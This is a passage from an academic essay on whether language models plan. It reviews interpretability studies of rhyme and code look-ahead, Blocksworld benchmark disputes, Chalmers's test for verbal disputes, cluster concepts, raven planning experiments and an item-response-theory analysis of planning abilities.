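To test whether these features caused the correct answers, the researchers switched them off in cases where a model had answered correctly, and performance on the "an" sentences fell. Where a model had answered wrongly, they multiplied the features' activity by five, and performance on the "an" sentences improved sharply, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Amplifying randomly chosen features didn't help. Switching the original features off or amplifying them had little effect on sentences that need "a", presumably because a model can get those right by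 default.

Two simpler explanations are possible. The first is that the "accountant" feature favours "an" directly, as a side effect of how the network stores words. The researchers tested this by holding the model's other features fixed, so that only direct effects remained. Amplifying the accountant feature then hurt about as often as it helped, so most of its influence must pass through features in between. The second is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word, and so has nothing to plan. Hanna and Ameisen reply with another of their tasks, in which a model continues "There were 5 dogs but 4 left". It has to write "is" rather than "are" because the number to come is 1, and nobody would treat "is 1" as one word. Some smaller models could work out the number but didn't use it to choose the verb, and wrote the equivalent of "there are 1 dog".

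This is the clearest case of backward planning in an open model, meaning one that outsiders can download and examine. But the planned word comes directly after the word it influences. A couplet is a harder test because the distance is longer.

### Couplets in smaller models

Nainani and colleagues gave Haiku's carrot prompt to Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The model wrote, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They ran their procedure for each word of the line and found no feature that passed both tests. Features favouring "habit" began to matter only at the last step. Some of the features behind that step responded to sounds, and others to words about compulsion, such as "had to grab". Together they seem to have produced a rhyme that also fit the meaning.

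So Gemma-2-2B improvised where Haiku had planned, and both couplets rhyme. However, the finding comes from one prompt, and the team's tools could only detect features in one type of network component.

Hanna and Ameisen studied rhyme on a larger scale, with 985 opening lines on 43 topics. The biggest Qwen-3 model they tested completed about 60% of them with an exact rhyme. In most of the cases they examined, the model showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features indicating that the line was about to end became active and caused the model to retrieve the rhyming sound from the end of the first line.

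They then suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and amplified the features for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the features did control the ending, and the words before the ending changed too. To test whether those words now led up to the new rhyme, they removed the last word from both the altered and original lines and asked the model to complete each, while still steering it towards the new sound. It reached the new rhyme about equally often from both. Because the altered words had done nothing to prepare the ending, Hanna and Ameisen concluded that these models plan rhymes forward but hardly backward.

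Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more optimistic conclusion with a simpler method and 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activity at one position over many lines with one rhyme, such as "pain", and over many lines with another, such as "sick", then took the difference. They *steered* the model towards a new rhyme by adding this difference to its activity at a single token. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhyme at all. Steering also changed the middle of the line. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma-2 with 9 billion parameters wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

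Their test of backward planning left out the first line. They took second lines that a model had written, removed the last word, and had the model complete each line with nothing to indicate that it came from a poem. All the models returned to the original rhyme more often than chance. For example, "trick" is a natural way to finish "And stood for years, enduring every" even for a reader who has not seen "brick" in the line before. The team concluded that this kind of planning is universal and present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

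The disagreement is partly about the test. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it completed the line, which may have hidden a small contribution from the words. Maar and colleagues removed every influence except the words, but they only tested whether the result beat chance, and a line's words may make its ending slightly easier to predict even if the model didn't choose a word at the start. The results are compatible if small models shape their lines slightly and mostly near the end. Maar and colleagues have evidence for this in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, where two *attention heads*, components that carry information from one position to another, kept track of the end of the first line throughout the second but usually affected the choice of words only towards the end.

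### Where the rhyme is stored

Maar and colleagues may also have steered something other than a plan. In all their models, steering worked at the last word of the first line, which the second line has to rhyme with. Changing the activity there may change the model's record of what it has read, which a model that improvises would also need. Steering at the line break, where Lindsey and colleagues had found Haiku's planned words, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2 with 9 billion parameters and Gemma-3 with 27 billion.

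In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined this difference by running a model on two opening lines that differed only in the last word, for example "doom" and "dread". They copied the model's activity at one position from the "dread" run into the "doom" run and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "dread". In one successful case, it ended with "a creaking bed". The table shows how often the rhyme switched in four of their 14 models when they copied the activity of all layers at one position.

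| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used information stored at the line break. In its earlier layers the rhyme depended on the last word, but from about layer 30 it depended on the line break. Five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the effect Ma and Rui could produce there. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between this model and the others is too large for that to matter.

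Probes, however, could decode the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break in the largest model of each family, including the Qwen and Llama models that did not use it. Ma and Rui's result therefore supports Hanna and Ameisen's objection to probes with a case in which information was present but unused.

Ma and Rui conclude that only one of their models had formed a plan at the line break, while Maar and colleagues say that planning is universal. Yet both teams found that steering affects Gemma-3-27B at the line break and other models at the last word. They disagree about whether an effect at that word, the one to be rhymed, reveals a plan.

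### How far ahead models look

In ordinary prose, models seem to carry information about upcoming words only a short distance ahead. Ma and Rui trained probes on general text to predict the token that a model would write one, two or more places later. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than a guess based on how common each token is. In couplets, the rhyme also came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but the probes did far better. So the models appear to carry information that far when the form of the text requires it. But these probes predict one exact token, so they could miss a vaguer expectation about the topic of the next sentence.

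Looking ahead is more useful in programming, because an early symbol can commit the writer to a particular solution. Nainani and colleagues studied 60 short Python tasks that Gemma-2-2B solved. They could classify 24 of them, finding planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which the code refers to with the number 1 because Python counts from zero. A feature for "1" was already active eight tokens before the 1, when the model chose between a comma and a closing bracket. The comma leaves room for the instruction that contains the 1. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket and its program failed. They found no rule that predicted whether the model would plan or improvise on a given task.

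Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared tasks that need different amounts of foresight. They trained small models from scratch, some on sentences from an artificial grammar and others on finding paths through a network of numbered points. They then measured how much a model's activity before its first output token revealed about its state at each later step. On the grammar, this fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token, but on path-finding it stayed high. For short paths with two points between start and goal, the early activity revealed more about the second point than the first, and the researchers suggest that the model was working backwards from the goal.

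Their measure captures a statistical connection but doesn't establish that a model uses the information. They acknowledge this limit by comparing values only within the same experiment. The models were also tiny and were trained on only one kind of problem. Still, the result fits the other studies' finding that models look further ahead when doing so helps with the task.

Size also seems to matter, although even Hanna and Ameisen's largest model seldom planned more than a few words ahead. They suggest that this is partly because of how models learn. During ordinary training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still receives the correct text, with "an", before it predicts the next word. Its mistake doesn't affect its later predictions, so training puts little pressure on it to plan. Reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalizes a model for text it has written itself,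 could create more. Developers use it heavily for reasoning models, but the models in these experiments are all smaller or older than the leading ones of 2026, so the results don't show how far ahead current systems plan.

### Whether they hold several options

Haiku seems to come close to meeting the comparison criterion, which requires a planner to weigh alternatives. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, and Haiku used "habit" when researchers suppressed "rabbit". But any language model ranks many possible next words at every step. Finding two candidates for a later word shows that this ranking can happen early, not that Haiku compared how a line ending in each would go and chose the better one.

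Gemma-2-2B gave a stranger result before it had received *instruction tuning*, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. The task was to compute tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. The correct formula contains the factor n + 2. Nainani and colleagues found a feature that represented this "2" in advance and another that represented a minus sign, which belongs to a wrong formula. The model wrote the wrong formula, but when they suppressed the minus-sign feature, it wrote the correct one. So it held two plans at once and followed the wrong one, which means it meets the look-ahead criterion for planning but fails the result criterion.

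Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested for alternatives more systematically. Each path-finding problem had two correct paths, such as 1–11–8–2 and 1–17–13–2, and an incorrect decoy path that shared no intermediate points with them. When a model gave one correct path, they measured how much its earlier activity revealed about the other. On short paths, the activity revealed 7.6 times as much about the unused correct path as about the decoy. On longer paths, the ratio was 1.45, and the model found a correct path only 60% of the time. This is better evidence that models keep alternatives available, though they might do so without comparing them.

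### Whether choosing a word ahead is planning

A sceptic can accept all these findings and say that they concern something much simpler than planning. In the three-block problem the steps interfere with each other, and the right first move, unstacking C, makes sense only because of what it allows later. But when the model writes towards "rabbit", it has one target and a few words in which to reach it, almost any opening will do, and no word makes another physically impossible. A system could therefore be excellent at rhyming and still fail badly at Blocksworld.

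Hanna and Ameisen's general account of planning gives the sceptic some support. They describe planning as reasoning about which actions to take, and in which order, to reach a goal. But their two conditions test whether a target influences what comes before it, and a model could meet both without having to put several steps in the right order.

Defenders of the look-ahead criterion have a good reply to part of this. People also plan what they are going to say, and psychologists who study speech call this "planning" without requiring anything like solving a block-stacking problem. Maar and colleagues make this comparison in discussing Kambhampati's argument that a system with a fixed amount of time per word cannot be reasoning in a principled way. They accept that the argument also applies to planning inside the network, but reply that models may still manage a simpler, rule-of-thumb kind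 of planning, as people do, and that writing the next line of a poem doesn't require more.

They can also point out that neural networks can represent chains of dependent actions. Nainani and colleagues cite work on Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network chess program, in which researchers found that the network represents good moves up to three turns ahead, counting each player's turn separately. They cite another study in which a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, represented the sequence of pushes needed to solve it. In both games an early move can ruin a later one. But these networks learned by playing, and neither is a language model, so the examples leave open whether a chatbot has learned to do the same.

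The objection works against anyone who infers from the rhymes that language models can solve planning problems, but not against the narrower claim that they sometimes choose a later word first and write towards it, because that claim doesn't involve a chain of actions. Researchers could test whether models also look ahead in this way when they solve planning problems. They could take a model that solves the three-block problem and look for a representation of "B on C" when it writes the first action, unstacking C. If suppressing that representation changed the first action, the model would be looking ahead as the rhyme studies describe, in a problem where the order of the steps matters.

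## The view that the dispute is merely verbal

The sceptics' and optimists' experiments do not contradict each other, because they concern different models doing different things. GPT-4 failed almost every Blocksworld problem with disguised names, newer models have written valid plans several hundred steps long, and Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the word "rabbit" internally before it began the line that ends with it. So the two sides may agree about what language models do and disagree only about which of these things to call planning.

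### What both sides accept

For its July 2026 essay on AI reasoning, Quanta Magazine interviewed critics such as Kambhampati and Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, as well as Sébastien Bubeck, who works at OpenAI and promotes its reasoning models to scientists. None of them denied that such models can produce significant and accurate results, and they accepted that a failure in one model, especially a small open one, may not recur in the newest commercial systems.

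Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) make a similar concession in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, where they call it "beyond dispute" that intermediate text seems to improve models' performance. Both the essay and the paper are about reasoning, but the sceptics treat planning as a kind of reasoning, so the concession should cover planning too.

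Researchers who work with formal planning problems agree on more than that. Corrêa and colleagues have the best results on the optimists' side, and they accept most of what the sceptics say:

- Earlier language models could not reliably solve even simple planning problems.
- Names still matter. Every model in their comparison that solved any problems solved fewer when random strings replaced the names.
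- Language models are neither sound nor complete, so someone has to check their plans.
- Classical planners are far cheaper. They run on one processor core and usually finish within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1, one of the language models in the comparison, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory.

The two sides give similar advice, and an engineer who followed either side would build roughly the same system. Kambhampati recommends letting a language model propose plans and a separate verifier check them. Corrêa and colleagues checked every plan this way and suggest combining the flexibility of language models with the guarantees of classical planners.

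A sceptic can also accept the rhyme findings without abandoning any of their claims. Kambhampati describes a model as reconstructing a likely text word by word, which is compatible with choosing "rabbit" early because he is describing the order in which the words come out. A network that retrieves patterns from its training text could retrieve a rhyme at the start of a line or at the end. Neither case changes the sceptics' evidence about stacking blocks.

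Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that people want a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls this reasoning. Someone who feels the same way about "planning" could ask what difference the answer makes, a question Chalmers recommends for suspected verbal disputes. If everybody agreed that language models plan, or that they do not, the models' scores would stay the same and engineers would still need a validator.

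In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) support part of this view. They note that researchers in different disciplines use words such as "reasoning" differently and risk talking past one another. But they think researchers also start from different assumptions, often unstated, about which evidence is relevant and how to interpret it. Two people could therefore agree on a definition of planning and on a model's score but disagree about what the score is evidence for, and that disagreement would not be merely verbal.

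### Banning the word

In the method of elimination, the parties stop using a disputed word and see whether they can still state something they disagree about. Drew McDermott proposed a version of this for computer scientists in 1976. He complained that programmers gave parts of their programs labels such as "UNDERSTAND" and then believed the labels. In a passage that Quanta Magazine quotes, he advised such a programmer to call the part "G0034" instead and see whether he could still convince anyone that it did some of the work of understanding. McDermott later introduced disguised names to the planning competition.

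The ban has to cover "reasoning" as well as "planning", because Kambhampati and Bubeck use "reasoning" in opposite ways. The five criteria can replace these words, since each amounts to a claim about what models do. The table lists each party's position on each claim. "Sceptics" means Kambhampati's group, "planner comparison" means Corrêa and colleagues, and "rhyme researchers" covers several teams. "None found" means that a party seems to have published no view on that claim.

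| Claim about language models | Sceptics | Planner comparison | Rhyme researchers | Bubeck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Result:* they produce valid sequences of actions for stated goals | GPT-4 mostly failed; o1-preview succeeded on small problems | Yes; the best model solved 245 of 360 problems, the best classical planner 234 | Limited, according to studies that one team cites | None found on action sequences; yes for mathematical proofs |
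| *Generality:* they succeed whatever the names and size | No; accuracy falls with strange names and longer problems | Largely; the best model solved 231 problems with random strings as names | None found | Blames some earlier failures on a training quirk in obsolete models |
| *Comparison:* they weigh alternatives before choosing | Doubtful; nothing about their training suggests that they search | No general claim; the best model often follows a set recipe in Blocksworld | Haiku had two candidate rhymes active at once | None found |
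| *Look-ahead:* they represent something they will write later, and this shapes what comes first | None found | None found | Yes, in some models and tasks | None found |
| *Guarantee:* their answers come with assurance that they are correct | No; a separate verifier has to provide it | No; a separate program checked every answer | None found | None found |

The parties directly disagree only in the row for generality. In the row for guarantees, the two parties with a view agree, and in the row for look-ahead, only the rhyme researchers have a view. The 2025 paper by Kambhampati and colleagues criticizes people who attribute thinking to language models, so it would have been a natural place for the sceptics to comment on look-ahead, but it does not cite the Haiku study.

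Chalmers holds that whether a dispute is verbal depends on the parties to it, so each pair of parties in the table has to be considered separately.

### Sceptics and rhyme researchers

Kambhampati's group has written that language models can't plan, and Maar and colleagues have written that implicit planning is universal among them. Maar and colleagues do not treat the two claims as contradictory. They cite the sceptics' tests as evidence that models have a limited ability to plan in what they write. For the network's internal activity, they claim only a "simpler, heuristic type of planning".

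They also define their terms so that the two claims cannot contradict each other. Planning is explicit when the plan is part of the model's output and implicit when it exists only in the model's internal activity. Hanna and Ameisen use "latent" to make the same distinction, and in a footnote they cite Kambhampati's 2024 position paper as work on planning that a model puts into words. Both teams have in effect already followed Chalmers's procedure of splitting a disputed word in two.

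The two sides' claims are compatible when stated without the word "plan". The rhyme researchers claim that some models represent the last word of a line before they write the line, and that this affects the words in between. The sceptics claim that language models alone cannot reliably find sequences of actions that will execute without errors.

The two sides may still disagree over the sceptics' argument about systems that spend a constant time on each word. If the sceptics meant that such a system cannot prepare for a later word at all, the rhyme experiments would contradict them. But their example was proving theorems, which can take unlimited computation, whereas finding a rhyme takes very little.

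Judging by the published statements, the dispute is merely verbal. This conclusion depends partly on the fact that the sceptics have not commented on the rhyme experiments. A sceptic who examined the experiments and concluded that the researchers had misinterpreted them would have a factual dispute with those researchers.

### Sceptics and the planner comparison

Kambhampati's group and Corrêa's team work in the same research field. They describe problems in the same formal language, take them from the same family of competition domains and use a validation program to check whether a plan works. When either team writes that a model produced a plan, the other knows exactly what happened. Any disagreement over the word "plan" must therefore come from what the sceptics require beyond a valid plan.

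Corrêa and colleagues accept the sceptics' results for older models, so only the newest models are in dispute. They write that strong performance in many kinds of planning problem signals "genuine reasoning ability rather than simply task memorization". Kambhampati's working hypothesis is still that the models are doing approximate retrieval.

These statements no longer contain "planning", but "genuine", "reasoning", "memorization" and "retrieval" may be just as unclear, so the method has to be applied again. Millière and Buckner note that a system may do well on new cases that resemble its training examples and still fail on cases that do not. Whether a current model does so is a factual question, and researchers can ask it without the suspect words: will a model that solves many problems of familiar kinds also solve equally hard ones that are unlike anything in its training text? Kambhampati's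 hypothesis suggests that it mostly won't. Corrêa and colleagues expect more, because their best model kept most of its score when they replaced the names.

Settling this question would probably settle the original dispute too, as Chalmers's rule requires:

- If models succeeded on such problems, Kambhampati would lose his main reason for refusing to call their successes planning.
- If models failed, Corrêa and colleagues could no longer treat high scores as a sign of something more than memory.

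The dispute is therefore only partly verbal, and the recipe in the table illustrates the verbal part. Corrêa and colleagues read the reasoning traces of their best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that in Blocksworld it often puts every block on the table and then builds the required towers from the bottom up. Applied to the three-block problem that starts with C on A, this recipe moves C to the table, then puts B on C and A on B. This is the shortest plan, and the two halves of the goal never interfere with each other.

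A builder who follows the recipe without slips will reach any possible arrangement and need not compare courses of action. Someone who defines planning as search would say that Gemini did not plan in these cases, while Corrêa and colleagues count them as solved. But the two sides could agree on every move the model made and differ only about the word "planning". A sceptic could also withhold the word from any system that lacks guarantees, and Corrêa and colleagues would agree that Gemini has none.

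Nobody in this dispute claims that a language model's answers come with proof, but some researchers believe that models can find and correct their own mistakes. Whether they can is a factual question, closely related to the one about guarantees. Kambhampati reports that GPT-4 did worse in his laboratory's tests when it checked its own work. Corrêa and colleagues did not need to take a side, because they used a validator to check answers.

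This makes the dispute partly verbal. The parties use "plan" differently when discussing search and guarantees, but they also have a factual disagreement about unfamiliar problems.

### Kambhampati and Bubeck

Kambhampati and Bubeck have been on opposite sides since GPT-4 appeared in 2023. Bubeck was first author on *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, an early study of GPT-4, which Kambhampati and colleagues list among the works that describe models as "thinking" before they answer. In 2026 both men spoke to Quanta Magazine about reasoning, but they spoke separately and were not replying directly to each other.

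Bubeck and Kambhampati agree that OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem. Bubeck said that the model reasons "like a human would", and that it did not need Lean, a program for checking proofs, because people don't use Lean when they reason. Kambhampati doubts that the text a model writes before its answer is a step-by-step account of how it gets there. He argues that, given how language models learn, producing such an account would be much harder than guessing the solution.

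Bubeck and Kambhampati disagree partly about what is worth studying. Bubeck finds it more productive to talk about what models can do than to add that they can do it only for some particular reason. Kambhampati thinks a scientist has to understand what a system does and what it cannot do. Two people could disagree about these priorities while sharing every belief about language models.

Another part of the dispute is factual, and the sceptics have already stated it without the disputed word. Kambhampati and colleagues ask whether the prompt and the intermediate text together lead logically to the solution. They set aside whether models reason as people do, which they consider hard to pin down, and they use a neutral name, "derivational trace", for the text that others call a reasoning trace. So they applied something very like the method of elimination to their own position, and a disagreement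 remained.

Bubeck and Kambhampati also interpret the same failure differently. In 2025 researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed in some surprisingly simple tests. Bubeck called the result wrong and attributed it to a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have. Kambhampati thinks the Apple team had found the inference horizon of those models, the problem length beyond which they fail. If he is right, the newest models should also collapse on longer problems. Bubeck thought it would be interesting to revisit the results.

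On these points the dispute is mostly factual. Without the word "reasoning", the two would avoid an argument over whether the model resembles a person, but they would still disagree about its text and its limits.

### Agreement that is only verbal

The two groups of optimists are probably in what Chalmers calls verbal agreement. Corrêa and colleagues say that the newest models might finally be able to plan, and the rhyme researchers say that models plan, so a summary of the field could easily count both as support for the same conclusion.

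Chalmers gives an example from linguistics with the same structure. One theorist calls a feature of language "semantic" if it belongs to an expression by convention, and another if it affects whether what someone says is true. The contrast between "and" and "but" is semantic only for the first theorist, and who "I" refers to on a given occasion is semantic only for the second. So neither definition is simply a stricter version of the other.

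A model can meet either the result criterion or the look-ahead criterion without meeting the other. Gemma-2-2B succeeded without look-ahead when it improvised its rhyme for the carrot couplet. Nainani and colleagues found that the model can also look ahead and still fail when they compared versions with and without instruction tuning on programming tasks. The untuned version was consistently correct on the tasks that the tuned version had solved by improvising. On tasks where the tuned version had looked ahead, the untuned version also looked ahead but solved fewer of them.

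The two groups disagree even after each says what it means. Corrêa and colleagues report that the best language models rival classical planners. Maar and colleagues, who study rhyme, still describe the explicit planning abilities of current models as limited in 2026, citing studies from 2023 to 2025. They therefore side with Kambhampati against their fellow optimists on whether models can find valid sequences of actions, presumably because the studies they cite are older than the latest results.

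The two criteria differ, but the abilities behind them may be connected. In one task that Nainani and colleagues studied, Gemma-2-2B had to write a program that arranges a list of digits into the largest possible number. A feature for "sort" was active before the model wrote the first word of its program. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model wrote a different program, which failed every test. Looking ahead contributed to a correct result in this case. Nobody seems to have checked whether it also contributes when a model solves Blocksworld problems.

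Researchers who study rhyme in language models also use "planning" in different senses. Ma and Rui call a position in the network *planning-compatible* if a probe can read the coming rhyme there much better than at other positions, and a *causally active planning site* if replacing the activity there redirects the rhyme. Stated without the word "planning", their dispute with Maar and colleagues is about whether the activity at the last word of the first line already contains a choice of the next rhyme. That question is factual and much narrower than whether models plan.

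Even people who all use the result criterion may be treating separate abilities as one. Huang and colleagues found two planning abilities in the models they tested, and strength in one did not make up for weakness in the other.

### What changing scores prove

The parties to a wholly verbal dispute already agree on the facts, so it may seem that new test scores could not affect it. New scores clearly did affect the dispute over planning, which looks like a quick refutation of the view that it is merely verbal.

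The argument is incomplete, because new facts can end even a merely verbal dispute. Suppose two people agree that a boy is 180 centimetres tall but disagree about whether he is tall, because one draws the line at 175 and the other at 185. If he grows to 190, both will call him tall, though neither was ever wrong about his height. Rising scores could end a verbal dispute over planning in the same way, if models came to exceed everyone's standard. The history counts against the merely verbal view only if the scores contradicted something one side believed about the models themselves.

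Around 2023, a wave of papers credited GPT-4 and similar models with the ability to plan, but the sceptics' tests showed how often GPT-4 failed. Anyone who had expected it to solve small Blocksworld problems reliably was wrong, whatever they meant by "planning". Later optimists have accepted the correction. Corrêa and colleagues confirmed it with their own harder set of 360 problems. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, while GPT-4.1 solved 20, and none once random strings replaced the names.

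Later scores counted against the sceptics. GPT-5 solved 205 of the same problems with ordinary names and 152 with random strings. What the sceptics had said about GPT-4 remains true however well GPT-5 performs, but they had also made claims about language models in general. In 2024 Kambhampati wrote that nothing in the training or use of these models even remotely suggested that they could do principled reasoning, and his group claimed in the title of its position paper that they can't plan. Kambhampati also told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models are language models with more specific training, so he can hardly reply now, as another sceptic might, that GPT-5 is a different kind of system because it is a reasoning model.

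The dispute has therefore been partly factual so far, and each side was wrong about something. But it may no longer be factual, because people who settle their disagreements about the facts can easily be left disagreeing only about words. One might suspect this of Kambhampati, because he describes models as approximate retrievers in 2026 much as he did in 2024, although their scores rose enormously in between. Perhaps he uses "planning" and "reasoning" in a way that would keep him from applying either word to a language model, whatever its score.

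Statements from Kambhampati's group suggest that the dispute is not merely verbal. Kambhampati and colleagues say that it is unwise to rely on a model's intermediate text for safety monitoring until there is more than circumstantial evidence that the text corresponds to computations inside the model. They thus name a finding that would change their advice, which they would have no reason to do if they were defending only a definition. A score is the wrong kind of evidence for this correspondence, because a model could get the right answer with or without it.

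### What they still dispute without the word

With "planning", "reasoning" and "thinking" all banned, the parties still give different answers to these questions:

- When a model solves many problems about sequences of actions, will it also solve equally hard ones that are unlike anything in its training text?
- Does every model's accuracy collapse once problems reach a certain length, or did the collapse that researchers saw in 2025 come from a fault in how developers had trained those models?
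- Does the text that a model writes before its answer lead to that answer by steps that follow from one another, or does it help in some other way?
- Can a model find the mistakes in its own answer when no other program or person checks it?

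## The view that planning is several abilities, each a matter of degree

Some researchers treat planning as several abilities, each of which a system can have to some degree. They think the five criteria give the wrong kind of answer, because by those criteria a system either plans or does not. For them, the useful question about a language model is how much of each ability it has.

This view claims both that planning consists of several abilities and that each is a matter of degree. Either claim could be true without the other, since height is a single quantity that comes in degrees, while a pilot's checklist has many items that are each either done or not done. If both claims are true, two people who agree on all of a model's scores learn nothing more by asking whether it "really" plans. The merely verbal view implies this too, but it leaves out the factual question of whether the abilities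 tend to occur together, which the graded view raises.

### Cluster concepts

A *cluster concept* applies to things that have enough of a set of features, though no single feature is required. The idea goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who asked in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) what all games have in common. Many games have winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball at a wall and catching it is playing without either. Many take skill, but some depend only on luck. Wittgenstein found no feature that all games share, only overlapping similarities, which he compared to the resemblances within a family, where a daughter may have her father's nose and her aunt's walk.

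The philosopher Richard Boyd developed a more demanding version for scientific categories such as biological species. Tigers tend to have stripes and four legs and to eat meat. A tiger born without stripes or missing a leg is still a tiger, so neither feature is required. But the features tend to occur together because tigers interbreed and inherit them from common ancestors. Boyd called this a *homeostatic property cluster*, a set of properties that usually occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Because of that mechanism, a zoologist who has seen only a paw print can justifiably predict what the animal eats.

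If "planning" is like "game", the word covers a loose family of activities, and we shouldn't expect a system that does one of them to do the others. If planning is a cluster in Boyd's sense, then finding some of its components in a system is a reason to expect the rest. The claim that planning is such a cluster could turn out to be false, which makes it more interesting than a remark about how the word is used.

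### Six components

The processes that researchers have called planning in language models differ in at least six ways:

- **How far ahead.** A system may prepare for the next word, the end of a line or something that will happen tomorrow. In ordinary prose, the models that researchers have probed seem to look only a few words ahead internally.
- **How specific.** A writer may know only the topic of the next paragraph, while a classical planner's output names every action and every object.
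- **How many options.** A system may have one continuation in view or compare several.
- **How many dependent steps.** These are steps that work only because earlier ones prepared for them. A shopping list may have forty items and no dependent steps. The three-block problem has only six actions, but almost all of them depend on an earlier one.
- **Written or internal.** The plan may be in the text that the model writes or only in the activity of the network.
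- **Stable or revised.** A system may settle on a plan once or reconsider it at every step.

Only the first four are matters of degree. A written plan differs from an internal one in where it is, not in how much planning it involves. Revision raises a different problem, because the best amount lies somewhere in the middle. A planner that never reconsiders will carry on after something has gone wrong, and one that reconsiders constantly may make no progress.

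The components also vary separately, at least in the clearest examples. A chatbot's wedding plan may cover a year but contain hardly any steps that interfere with one another. Claude 3.5 Haiku looked one line of verse ahead when it chose "rabbit", but its target was a particular word. The list gives no way to decide which case involves more planning.

### What ravens do with a stone

Biologists have had a similar argument about animals. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, credited ravens with planning for events up to 17 hours away. They tested five hand-raised birds on two tasks. In one, a raven learned that a particular stone opened a box of food. In the other, it learned that a person would trade it food for a token. The experimenters then offered the useful object on a tray with three useless ones while the box or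 the person was absent, so the bird could use its choice only after a delay.

With a delay of 15 minutes, the ravens chose the token on 143 of 144 occasions. With a delay of 17 hours, they chose and used the stone in 89% of trials and the token in 96%. In another experiment, Kabadayi and Osvath added a piece of food to the tray, which a bird could have at once if it gave up the useful object. The ravens still chose the stone or token about 73% of the time, and the rate rose to 100% when they could use the object immediately. The researchers concluded that the birds took into account how long they would have to wait for the reward.

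Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, asked whether a simple learning mechanism could produce the same behaviour. His simulated animal stores a value for each action in each situation, and also a value *w* for each thing it encounters. When it goes from one thing, S, to the next, S′, it updates the value of S:

Δ*w*(S) = α × [*u*(S′) + *w*(S′) − *w*(S)]

Here *u* is an inborn value, which is high for food and zero for a stone, and α sets the speed of learning. Lind used α = 0.2 and gave the better food a value of 6. If all learned values start at zero, the value of the box rises to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 the first time the bird opens it with the stone. The stone gains nothing yet, because the box still had no value when the bird reached it. The second time, the stone gains 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 and the box rises to 2.16. With repetition, value spreads backwards from the food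 to the box and from the box to the stone, until the bird picks up the stone even when there is nothing to use it on.

Lind ran 500 simulated subjects through the training and the tests. They chose the useful objects far more often than the useless ones, did somewhat worse when the tray held food and the reward was delayed, and were nearly perfect without the delay. He explains the last result without appealing to a sense of time: birds that chose the right object were rewarded every time when there was no delay, but only every second time when there was one. The simulation did worse than the real ravens with the stone, and a version in which objects could not acquire value failed altogether. Lind concludes only that the raven study does not rule out associative learning.

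Defining planning did little to settle whether ravens can plan. *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (Osvath and Kabadayi 2018), as quoted by Lind, defines flexible planning as making decisions about futures that the animal cannot currently perceive, in areas where it has no inborn predisposition. Lind's simulated ravens meet this definition, though he stresses that his model cannot imagine outcomes. *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids* (Hampton 2019) concludes that the experiments with real ravens had not demonstrated planning.

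The list of components helps locate the disagreement over the ravens. Both sides agree on how long the ravens waited, how many objects they chose from and how short the chain of actions was. They disagree about specificity, meaning whether a raven prepares for a particular coming event or just values the object. Researchers can test this. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, crows chose a tool after watching experimenters set up one apparatus or another, and three of the four birds matched their choice to the apparatus they had seen. A fixed preference for one tool cannot explain this, but a model that learned a separate value for each pairing of tool and apparatus might.

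Lind's reply to the raven researchers and Kambhampati's account of language models both explain impressive behaviour by learned associations. But Lind wrote his explanation as a program, so it could be tested against the birds' choices, and the simpler version failed. Nobody seems to have done the same for Kambhampati's explanation, approximate retrieval.

### Eight tasks and two formulas

The six components come from thinking about examples, but Huang and colleagues looked for components in test scores. They used ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 questions about formally described planning problems from 13 domains. The questions are split into eight tasks of 130 each, and a program checks the answers.

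The team tested open models from three families, Qwen, Gemma and Granite, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered the questions in up to three ways: directly, after writing out its reasoning, and inside an agent program, where it kept notes in files on the states still to explore, those already visited and the dead ends.

To infer abilities from the answers, the team borrowed *item response theory* from educational testing. The theory gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b* on the same scale. The probability of a correct answer depends on the margin between them:

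*p* = σ(θ − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

A margin of 0 gives a chance of 0.5, a margin of 2 gives 0.88, and a margin of −1 gives 0.27. In this study, each test-taker is a model working in one of the three ways.

With two abilities, there is a choice about how they combine. In the *compensatory* formula they add up, so that a surplus of one makes up for a shortage of the other:

*p* = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − *d*)

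Here *d* is the overall difficulty of the question. In the *noncompensatory* formula, the question has a separate difficulty for each ability, and the model has to succeed on both:

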